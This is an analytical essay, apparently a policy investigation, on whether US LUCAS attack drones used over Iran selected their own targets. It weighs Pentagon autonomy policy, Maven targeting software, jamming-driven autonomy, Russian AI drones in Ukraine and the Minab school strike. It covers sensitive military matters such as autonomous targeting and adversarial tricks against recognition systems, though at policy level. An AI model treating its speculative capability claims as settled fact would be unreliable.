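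Cooper did not mention LUCAS specifically in either remark, but his claim about every decision to shoot covers the drones too. He commanded the operation, so he was in a position to know, but it would also have been very awkward for him to say anything else.

Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's programme for buying small attack drones, gave a weaker assurance. He told the March hearing that operators "are on the loop on this 100 percent of the time". "On the loop" usually means that a person can stop an attack but need not approve it. Metz was talking about small drones rather than LUCAS, and he may not have chosen the word "on" carefully, because Reed had just told him that he had 28 seconds to answer.

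Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, suggested that commanders want control because they have little use for a drone that might attack the wrong thing. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He nonetheless wants Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

### Kahn's argument and the older weapons

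Lauren Kahn told The Washington Times that the LUCAS drone itself "is not an autonomous weapon system". She was applying the definition in the directive she had helped to write, which depends on whether a system selects and engages targets. The anti-jamming guidance that the military has publicly acknowledged keeps the drone on course to a target but does not choose the target. LUCAS can therefore have what she called "autonomous capabilities at certain elements" without being an autonomous weapon.

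The argument is valid for the acknowledged functions. But Marks would not discuss what else is inside the drone, and a function the military keeps secret could change the conclusion.

Kahn also pointed to precedents. The Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, a combat system on Navy ships, have operated in autonomous modes for decades without attracting the same scrutiny. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists both alongside the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

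In those modes, the older systems do more on their own than LUCAS has been shown to do. The comparison supports Kahn's narrow point about anti-jamming, because if officers can remain in command of a ship whose weapons fire automatically, they should also be able to remain in command of a drone that only holds its course. The comparison would be weak for a drone that searched a town for targets, since air-defence weapons mostly fire at incoming objects, whereas an attack drone flies to places where people live.

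Homing missiles are a closer match, because armed forces use them to attack and often cannot recall them. In a passage that ARI quotes, Paul Scharre wrote that people can keep control of a weapon without steering it, as long as they "remain in charge of authorizing targets for engagement". By this standard, a LUCAS that loses its data link over Iran is much like a fire-and-forget missile after the pilot has turned back.

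In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), retired Air Force officer Dean Korsak compared autonomous weapons to land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to recall once laid. The military has long used land mines, but few people would consider them a model of human control.

### Support or control

Kahn's argument does not cover the software that helps officers find and rank targets before a drone takes off. To defend the use of that software, the Pentagon's supporters can cite a distinction made by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. He told Task & Purpose that the critical difference was "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The US military has long automated parts of targeting. Deptula is concerned with whether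 commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, said his command collected so much information about terrorist groups that it often left much of it unused because it had too few analysts. Software that processes the rest supports the officer by providing more information, but the officer still decides.

A program might flag a missile launcher in satellite images and put it near the top of a list. If an officer asks for a second image, sees that the "launcher" is a fuel lorry and removes it from the list, the program has supported a human decision. If the program sends the coordinates to a waiting drone unless somebody objects within a minute, it controls the attack. Deptula's distinction handles both cases easily, but it is much less help when an officer could reject any entry on the list and in practice accepts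 them all.

### Why jamming pushes towards autonomy

The military case for letting drones operate alone is strongest where the enemy jams their communications. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described the sequence at the March hearing. A pilot controls a drone by radio, and the enemy blocks the frequency. The pilot's side switches frequencies, and in time the enemy learns to block those too. The next step is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, as many forces already do.

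Metz said companies had tried several of these solutions at a recent test in a Georgia forest, where drones had to hit targets 10 kilometres away. Some used fibre-optic cable, and others used software that recognised the target over the last 100 metres. The Pentagon planned to deny the drones both satellite navigation and communications in the next round, in August.

LUCAS flies too far to be controlled through a cable. If jamming cuts its link, it can turn back, come down, continue to the coordinates its crew loaded, or look for a target by itself. ARI, which opposes fully autonomous attacks, calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop, since without autonomy the drone "goes inert" instead of continuing its mission.

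If a drone loses its link and continues to preloaded coordinates, it is reasonable to say that a human decided, because someone chose the target before the link failed. That claim is harder to support if the drone searches for a target itself. Jamming explains why no operator can help the drone, but letting it choose a target needs a further justification. Advocates usually argue that targets such as missile launchers move, so a drone that no operator can redirect has to recognise a launcher by itself to have a chance of hitting one.

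ARI replies that jamming also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake during an attack. A drone that misidentifies a lorry as a launcher will attack it, because the jamming cuts off the people who might have noticed the error. ARI says the arguments for and against autonomy come from "the same set of facts".

Rivals add to the pressure. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace human decision-makers with AI, and that the United States was not. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Rounds told NOTUS that US policy had to consider what adversaries were doing, and that any policy could be out of date within six months.

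These arguments are serious, but the stronger they are, the less anyone should rely on the Pentagon's assurances that the military will never let a jammed drone choose its own targets.

### Approval without time to judge

ARI does not dispute that people approved the strikes on Iran. It describes how US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to find and rank targets, and says that humans decide what to do with them. But ARI says "the problem is not the absence of a human in the kill chain", because the person may be present and still have no real influence on what happens.

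ARI argues that someone approving an attack exercises judgment only if they understand roughly how the targeting system works, know what is happening around the target, and can question what the machine has produced. It takes these conditions from a study of air-defence crews by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts. Operators who don't meet them "approve rather than decide".

The conditions are hard to meet in combat. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias, and ARI cites research that found this bias gets worse when time is short. Training helps, but it does not give people more time to check.

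ARI's main example comes from the 2003 Iraq war. A Patriot unit shot down a friendly Tornado jet less than ten seconds after the operator detected it. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. Later, a tactical director, who supervised the firing units, ordered launchers to ready status. The director meant only to prepare them, but the change caused the system to engage automatically, and it hit another friendly aircraft. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

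The new procedure had put a person in the loop. That person gave the order that set off the missile but had not decided to fire it.

Kahn cites the Patriot as evidence that the military has managed automation for decades, while ARI uses the same example to show how badly that management can go. Both can be right, since decades of mostly uneventful service can still include some terrible accidents.

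ARI thinks newer software makes the problem worse. Older systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a particular result. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from examples, and they can give wrong results with high confidence when an input differs from those examples. Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When US personnel wanted to use it to track refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine.

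An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made a recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on it. A busy officer looking at a ranked list could not easily spot a similar trick used against a military system.

ARI writes that in this war it "remains unclear" whether analysts can properly assess the recommendations they receive. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that officers would have had about seventy seconds per target on a day with a thousand strikes.

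Shanahan's remarks fit both the Pentagon's account and ARI's. Asked whether a person would have checked every one of the first day's targets, he answered, "Absolutely, positively, must be." He said a three-star commander usually decides, relying on a professional staff, but would probably approve a fixed site from the existing target list very quickly. A target that appears during the fighting can go through the whole process in under ten minutes. Shanahan had also seen commands run through their planned targets in about two weeks and then demand more. He fears that if AI makes new targets easy to find, officers will start "rubber-stamping" them.

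The worry applies even if AI did not make the mistake. Shanahan suspected that the Minab strike came from an old entry in a target database and that people had failed to notice the school. Feldstein thought that, whether a person or a machine was at fault, officers had been inclined to accept the information in front of them without asking how old it was. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer drew a similar lesson, calling it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

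It is less clear how far the argument applies to the LUCAS strikes. A Patriot crew has only seconds to decide because something is flying towards it. A one-way drone may take an hour or more to arrive, and if its target is a building, officers could have studied it for weeks. ARI's criticism would then be weak, but it would be strong if the drones' targets came from a ranked list on the first night of the war.

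### Where the accounts part

The simplest disagreement is about what the drones did. A crew either loaded a fixed target or gave the drone something to search for, and the mission files presumably show which. If every file contained coordinates that an officer had approved, Gordon would be wrong about these drones, though Human Rights Watch could still be right about where the Pentagon is heading. If any file contained an area to search and a type of target to attack, Cooper's statement would be hard to defend. Neither finding would refute ARI's argument, which concerns the officer rather than the drone.

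The files would not settle whether approval before launch counts as control. Suppose an officer approved a strike on a radar site in the morning and a LUCAS drone hit it at noon, with no data link in between. By the Pentagon's account, and by Scharre's standard for homing missiles, a human controlled that strike because a human authorised the target. Kelly asked about the moment when a weapon selects or engages a target, and in this example no human was involved at that moment. ARI would ask how long the officer spent on the decision, what the officer looked at, and whether anyone in the room could have said no.

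They also disagree about who should answer when a strike goes wrong. The Pentagon puts responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. Human Rights Watch doubts that this would work for autonomous weapons, because their opacity and unpredictability would make it difficult to hold operators or developers to account. Gordon, drawing on the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, places the true responsibility for an AI-guided drone swarm at the point when people first imagine and design it.

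ARI's view on this is close to hers, though it accepts far more of the Pentagon's account. It regards brittle and opaque software as a design problem rather than an operator's problem, and says the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed by the time it reaches the troops. An operator who has ten seconds to respond to a system reporting high confidence chose neither the time limit nor the system, but under the Pentagon's rule is still among the first to answer for the result.

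## Whether the drones could choose their own targets, and whether they did

The LUCAS drones that US forces sent against Iran in February and April could fly a route on their own, and an operator could probably redirect some of them by satellite. Public sources do not establish whether any of them could choose its own target, because most of the available information about the drone's software comes from companies, trade publications and unnamed officials.

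Press reports use "autonomous" for four different abilities: flying a route without a pilot, coordinating with other drones, homing in on a target that a person has chosen, and choosing a target without a person. Developers can add these one at a time. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukraine's drones improves functions such as navigation and target recognition without making the whole weapon autonomous. The Ukrainian military nonetheless uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned".

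### Flying a route and resisting jamming

SpektreWorks, the Arizona company that makes LUCAS, had not published detailed specifications for the drone when *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* described it (Parsch, 2025). The company does publish figures for the FLM 136, a very similar drone sold as a target for air-defence training, and articles about LUCAS often use those figures.

The Pentagon put the range of LUCAS at 434 nautical miles (804 km) in a fact sheet of 12 March, according to FlightGlobal. The only speed figure available is for the target drone. The defence news site TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) gives it a cruising speed of around 74 knots and up to six hours in the air, but cautions that the combat version may differ. At 74 knots, LUCAS would need nearly three hours to reach a target 200 nautical miles away. A missile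 launcher could easily have driven off by then, so it matters whether a person or a machine can pick a new target during the flight.

It is not unusual for a drone to fly that far on its own. Army Recognition, a trade site, describes a drone that follows preprogrammed waypoints using satellite navigation and an inertial system. An inertial system measures the drone's accelerations and turns and calculates its position from them. It needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it, but its errors grow over time.

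Jamming can block satellite navigation, which makes the drone less accurate, or the link to the operator, which leaves nobody able to redirect it. LUCAS can reportedly finish its route even if jammed. After a few hours on inertial navigation alone, it might hit the wrong building, and people on the ground could think the drone had chosen that building when it had not chosen anything. But Major General Marks would not discuss the anti-jamming feature in public, so it may involve more than inertial navigation.

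### Coordinating with other drones

Photographs that the Pentagon released in late 2025 show two versions of LUCAS. According to TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*, one seems suited to fixed targets. The other has what appears to be a swivelling camera on its nose and a small satellite terminal on its back. The drone with the terminal can act as a hub, exchanging data with plainer drones nearby by short-range radio and connecting them to an operator who may be very far away.

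OSMP, an online archive of munition images, also notes that LUCAS drones can communicate with one another in flight through a mesh network. A US official told TWZ that the design allowed "autonomous coordination" and suited swarm tactics. The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, adds, citing a single unnamed source, that a start-up called Noda provides software that lets people control several drones together.

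Software that coordinates drones can make real decisions while a person still chooses the targets. Suppose an officer approves attacks on three radars and a crew sends six drones, two for each. Iran shoots down both drones heading for one radar, and the software reassigns the other four so that at least one is heading for each radar. The software has decided which drone goes where, but the officer chose all three radars. If only two drones survived, the software would also have to decide which radar to spare, but it would still attack only radars the officer had approved.

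The Pentagon plans more ambitious swarming. In May 2026 the American drone software company Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software for LUCAS. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026), the company promised that the drones would "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", although one person would command the swarm.

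Newdick (2026) reports in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that Hivemind handles navigation, coordination and the general running of the mission, while operators keep the authority to strike and can redirect the swarm at any time. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, compared the arrangement to launching a cruise missile, where a person makes the decision and the AI then helps carry it out.

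Hivemind almost certainly played no part in the strikes of February and April. Tseng said in May that the company wanted to start flight tests in July and hold a demonstration in the autumn, and Newdick wrote that the drones had fought in Iran without AI pilots. This evidence is weaker for any LUCAS that flew near Iran in October or November, when Iran says it shot two down, because testing was due to begin before then. Tseng also said that fitting an AI pilot to one of Ukraine's attack drones had taken only eight weeks. No public report of the demonstration seems to have appeared by early December.

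### Homing on a target and choosing one

A drone needs a sensor to home in on a target. The plainer LUCAS has no obvious camera, so it probably flies to its coordinates and explodes there. In that case, it could not choose between a launcher and a lorry, because it would detect neither.

However, photographs might not reveal every sensor. TWZ speculated that another version could carry a radar-homing seeker like the Harpy's, though it had seen no such version.

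The version with a camera is harder to assess, because either a person or software could use the images to choose a target. An operator could watch the video by satellite, notice a launcher and order the attack, or software could find the launcher in the same images and attack it without an operator's approval. Army Recognition describes operators studying the area while the drone circles and confirming the attack, after which the drone dives by itself. In that case, the drone would be homing in on a target that a person had chosen.

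CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, credits LUCAS with AI that recognises objects by sight. CENTCOM has not mentioned such a function in its announcements. Even if the claim is correct, the drone may not choose its own targets. "Object recognition" could mean that the software draws a box around each vehicle to help an operator watching the video, keeps the camera on a vehicle the operator has already picked, or makes the drone dive on the first vehicle that matches. Only in the third case does the drone choose its target.

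Newdick also wrote that the US military requires a human "in or on the loop" for lethal action. Allowing the human to be only "on the loop" would still let a drone choose its targets, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop. Commanders may well require one in practice, but the policy is not evidence that they do.

Future versions of LUCAS would have more use for this ability. In October, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that the Army envisages launching long-range one-way drones at targets such as enemy warships. A ship can travel a long way during a flight of several hours, so coordinates loaded at launch would be out of date. An operator would have to send new ones, or the drone would have to find the ship by itself.

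### What a data link proves

Some of the drones over Iran probably had working satellite links. In May 2026 Reuters reported that SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network, had pressed the Pentagon to pay $25,000 a month for each LUCAS terminal instead of $5,000 (relayed in TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence*, 2026). Pentagon officials reportedly objected that the drones used the connection for only minutes or hours.

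A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the story was wrong, but the objection would make little sense if the terminals had been idle. It is better evidence than Reuters had in March, when its reporters knew that developers had paired LUCAS with satellite systems but, according to The New Arab, could not determine which ones were in use over Iran.

A working link means that an operator could have chosen the target, but not that one did. In January 2026 engineers tested a small drone over a range in Sweden, with a pilot on standby and a continuous connection. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The pilot never intervened. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) ("Without human intervention: Swedish AI drone chose its own target") describes the test.

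People had set the limits within which the drone could act. Amir (2026) stressed in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. But anyone who knew only that the drone's link to the pilot had stayed up might have concluded that the pilot picked the vehicle.

A dead link also doesn't prove that the drone picked its own target. TWZ notes that crews could fire LUCAS at fixed coordinates without any terminal, in which case someone would have chosen the target before launch.

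### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, because investigators could take its remains apart. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes what the *New York Times* learned from the investigators. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men.

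Ukrainian experts and officials examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones were Molniyas, which resemble model aeroplanes. They had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. Each also contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer from the petrol station attack was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its files. They found terrain images, which helped the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed which objects, including propane tanks, its AI model was trained to recognise and attack.

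Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

Most of these clues would be ambiguous on their own. A drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates or trailing a fibre-optic cable. A camera and terrain images might be used only for navigation. Recognition software is common in drones on both sides of the war, and it usually locks on to a target after a remote pilot has chosen it.

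The clues are much stronger together. The drone had software for finding propane tanks and no radio through which a pilot could have pointed one out. If a pilot had controlled it by cable, there would have been a spool in the wreckage. The code is the most useful clue, because a drone flying to coordinates would not need to recognize propane tanks.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module by itself seems weaker evidence than that, because Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups, and it runs whatever software its owner installs.

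The investigation has some gaps. Reporters photographed the modules in two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone also missed, and Kramer could only write that it had "most likely" chosen the propane tanks. The account of the code depends on officials from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising the threat.

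The headline also understates how much people had decided. They programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station, and it chose only what to hit when it arrived. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it as a "preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects.

The attack is hard to classify under the Pentagon's definitions, as is an order to attack any radar in a marked square. People chose the station, but the software would also have accepted a propane tank at the wrong station as a target.

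### Bakhmut and Libya

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone developer, has described a test in which drones had a much freer choice of targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises his account to *New Scientist*. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and adds that the drones had cut their communications link.

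If this is accurate, nobody chose those two soldiers or specified what kind of target to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, people had at least chosen the petrol station.

But the story depends on Kokhanovskyy. He is in a good position to know, though he is also building a battery of 64 largely autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. Neither article cites wreckage, code or video. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons of this kind may leave few operator logs or video feeds, so the lack of records would be unsurprising whether or not the test took place.

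Two other claims make it plausible that the drones could choose their own targets, though neither confirms what happened near Bakhmut. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. Just Security notes that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets on its own.

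A United Nations panel of experts is a more authoritative source, but its account of fighting in Libya in March 2020 is vaguer. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops allied with General Khalifa Haftar. The drones it listed were remotely piloted aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish attack drone. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

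WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, an NPR story, explains why this is not a documented autonomous killing. The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The Kargu-2 can work autonomously or under manual control, and Jack McDonald of King's College London noted that the panel had not made clear which mode was in use. The panel also wrote "or" between the two kinds of drone, so remotely piloted aircraft may have carried out the attacks it described. The word "programmed" might describe how these particular drones were set, or only how the model works.

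### What LUCAS wreckage has revealed

People outside the US military have apparently handled at least one LUCAS. In early March, video from Iraq showed residents with a nearly intact drone, which NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* described only as resembling a LUCAS. TWZ noticed a satellite terminal hanging from it on a cord. OSMP also holds a wartime image of what may well be the same drone, a LUCAS with a white square on a cable. OSMP's analysts think the square is a Starlink antenna.

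This wreckage provides little evidence of whether the drone chose its own target, judged by the tests from Zaporizhzhia. An operator could probably have communicated with the drone in flight through its terminal, which was impossible with the Molniyas. Nobody appears to have published the contents of any LUCAS's computer, which would be needed to determine whether this drone could recognise targets. The drone also came down in open country, so there is no target from which to infer how it was chosen.

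Iran may have more wreckage. METIS's *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sat 18th July 2026* (2026), an entry in a munitions database, relays a report that Iranian fishermen recovered a LUCAS from the Strait of Hormuz. METIS collects such reports automatically and warns that it cannot verify them. Iran's army has also said it shot down LUCAS drones in July, October and November.

If any of these reports is true, Iranian engineers have had months to examine the electronics. Their government would have a strong reason to publish any code showing that American drones chose their own targets, and it does not seem to have done so. This is slight evidence that the drones did not. It would be stronger if we knew that the computers were readable, but American engineers may have encrypted them, and a crash or seawater could have ruined them.

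There is even less public evidence about the strikes themselves. Samuel Bendett, a drone researcher at the think tank CNAS, told Task & Purpose just after the war began that it was unclear how US forces had used LUCAS. He added that the drones can loiter and strike "at appropriate time", which would fit either an operator waiting for a launcher to appear or a drone doing so on its own. Little more has become public since.

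The sea-drone attack on Bandar Abbas is the partial exception. The Corsairs hit a maintenance facility, and because it was a fixed target, a crew could have loaded its position. The attack can therefore be explained without the boats choosing their own target, although they might still have chosen what to hit inside the base, as the Molniya did at the petrol station.

### The records that would settle it

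The US military presumably has better evidence than any wreckage could provide. Four kinds of record would matter most.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission settings | Whether the crew loaded fixed coordinates, or an area to search and a type of target | Whether an operator changed the plan in flight |
| Link logs | When the drone had a connection and what orders an operator sent | Who or what chose the target if nobody sent an order |
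| Onboard video, including anything the software marked on it | What the camera saw and when the drone locked on | Whether a person or the software picked the object |
| Classification under Directive 3000.09 | Which functions officials reviewed and how they meant crews to use them | What a crew did in a particular strike |

Suppose a LUCAS hit a missile launcher at noon. If the mission settings contain the launcher's coordinates and the link log shows no later change, a person chose the target. If the settings contain only a search area, investigators would need to compare the log with the video. If the launcher came into view at 11:56 and an operator ordered an attack on it at 11:58, a person chose it during the flight. If the software marked the launcher at 11:58 and the drone dived without an order, the drone chose it.

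The log alone could mislead investigators. In the Swedish test, it would have shown an unbroken connection, which could be mistaken for supervision unless they noticed that the pilot sent no order. A LUCAS without a terminal may have no log at all, and investigators would then have to rely mostly on the mission settings.

CENTCOM could release some of this without revealing much about the drone. It has already published video of the July sea-drone attack, and The Jerusalem Post printed a still from it. For a LUCAS strike, a one-line statement of whether the crew had loaded fixed coordinates would be more informative than more video.

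The classification would mainly help to check the other records. The Department of Defense applies the directive to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", so if LUCAS has such a mode, officials should have considered it when classifying the drone. But the classification also depends on intended use, so they could still have classed the drone as semi-autonomous.

Investigators would also need to know which software each drone was running on the day of the strike. According to Small Wars Journal, an update can greatly expand a weapon's capabilities within a week. A LUCAS drone that could only fly to given coordinates in February might have been able to search for targets by November, and it could look identical in photographs from both months.

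## Whether approval before launch amounts to human control

If CENTCOM released the mission settings and they showed that an officer had approved fixed coordinates for every LUCAS, nobody could say that the drones had chosen their own targets. The settings still wouldn't show how far officers controlled what the drones hit, because an approval can be badly informed when the officer gives it or out of date when the drone arrives. Either fault can occur without the other. For example, a launcher might drive away an hour after an officer carefully approved the attack, or an officer might carelessly approve the wrong building minutes before a missile hits it.

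### How old an approval is at impact

At the 74-knot cruising speed of the similar target drone, a LUCAS would take almost six hours to cover its full range of about 500 miles. If an officer approved a strike at that distance at 6 a.m. and the crew launched at once, the drone would explode shortly before noon. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 550 miles an hour and would get there in under an hour.

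The real flights may have been much shorter, since the combat version could be faster and CENTCOM has not disclosed where the crews launched. But the flight is only part of the delay, because the officer relies on a picture or report that is already somewhat old, and the crew needs time to load and launch the drone. If a photograph is two hours old when the officer approves the strike, the launch takes another hour and the flight takes three, the photograph is six hours old when the drone hits.

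For a moving target, that is usually too long. A missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 13 km after 20 minutes and within 120 km after three hours, so a ninefold increase in time makes the search area 81 times larger. Roads and hiding places narrow the search, but the original coordinates are almost useless.

A radar on an uninhabited ridge, by contrast, will probably still be there in six hours, and the reasons for attacking it will probably still apply. Approval before launch looks like real control in this case, provided the officer had sound information.

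Many fixed targets fall somewhere in between, because the people around them come and go. An officer who approves a strike at 6 a.m. on a barracks next to a school might be right about the barracks but wrong about how many children will be within range of the blast, since the school is empty at dawn and full by mid-morning. Planners who know the school is there can allow for this, for example by attacking at night.

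A data link can let an operator reconsider an approval after launch. If the operator sees the drone's video two minutes before impact and can still call off the attack, the last human decision is two minutes old at impact, however long the flight was. Some LUCAS drones carried satellite terminals, but no public information establishes whether operators used them to check targets again after launch.

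### How Maven brings a target to an officer

Whether the approval was well informed depends on what the officer saw. For much of the Iran campaign, officers saw targets through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. No public source seems to establish that Maven supplied the targets for LUCAS.

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with Google as a partner. Palantir took over after Google withdrew in 2018. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes computer-vision programs that pick out objects such as vehicles, and a single display that combines their results with radar, satellite and text reports. Contractors trained the programs on drone footage and other images.

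In the Iran war, Maven did more than show objects on a map. According to the Arms Control Association, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that the software also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the munition. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes planners clicking and dragging items in one program to do in minutes what had taken hours or days.

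A possible target can enter this process when a sensor detects something or because an intelligence database already lists the site. Staff put it on a proposed list, the software suggests a unit, a weapon and a plan for attacking it, and an officer accepts or rejects the result. The officer could ask how old the underlying information is, but nothing about a finished plan prompts that question.

Finding an object is also much easier than knowing what it is. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the people inside as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third,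 Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the commander was wrong about who was in the vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

Published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and the current software may do much better. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system was correct less than 30% of the time. The figures don't show how many mistakes reached an approving officer, since analysts presumably caught some first.

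### From strike rates to minutes per target

Two figures often appear in arguments that officers had no time to think. One is that forces hit about 900 targets in the first 12 hours of the war, or one every 48 seconds. The other is a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had adopted Maven. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and it counted both choosing and rejecting a target as decisions. It set this goal before the war, and nobody has shown that US forces reached that rate over Iran.

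The figure of 900 circulated in press accounts of the opening assault and is harder to trace to an official record. A similar total has somewhat better support. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. It attributes the opening assault to US and Israeli forces together, whereas *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the thousand to the US air campaign. The difference matters because, if Israeli officers approved a good share of the targets, the Americans had more time for each of theirs.

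Even a reliable strike rate would not show how long each review took, because several teams can work at once. At one target every 48 seconds, 20 teams would each have 16 minutes per target, compared with 48 seconds for a single team. The table applies the same calculation to all four figures, assuming that the teams work without a break and each target needs only one review.

| Rate | One target every | With 5 teams | With 20 teams | With 100 teams |
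|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in a month | 3 min 19 s | 17 min | 66 min | 5.5 hours |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 s | 7 min | 29 min | 2.4 hours |
| 900 targets in 12 hours | 48 s | 4 min | 16 min | 80 min |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour (a goal) | 3.6 s | 18 s | 72 s | 6 min |

Steven Feldstein's estimate of about seventy seconds per target, on a day with a thousand strikes, is almost certainly too pessimistic because it is based on reviewing targets one at a time. CENTCOM has not disclosed how many teams it had, but Probasco found that with Maven, about 20 people in the corps could match a targeting operation that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people might form only five teams of four, giving each team four minutes per target at the 48-second rate.

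The calculation also assumes that officers approved targets at the same rate as forces struck them. They could have approved fixed sites weeks or months earlier. But Erfan writes that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Twenty teams working around the clock for three days on a thousand targets would have had 86 minutes for each, which seems enough to check whether a building is still a barracks.

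So the rates alone cannot show that approval was a formality. They put a limit on how careful the average review could have been, but that limit depends heavily on a number that nobody outside the military knows. A target that passed review but should not have is more informative.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The evidence points to Tomahawk cruise missiles, although writers about drones often mention the strike, which can suggest that a drone carried it out. According to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026), Iranian state media released video of weapons that looked like Tomahawks and pictures of Tomahawk components. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles. The strike is therefore not evidence of what LUCAS did, but it is the best-documented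 case of a target that passed through Maven and human approval and turned out to be wrong.

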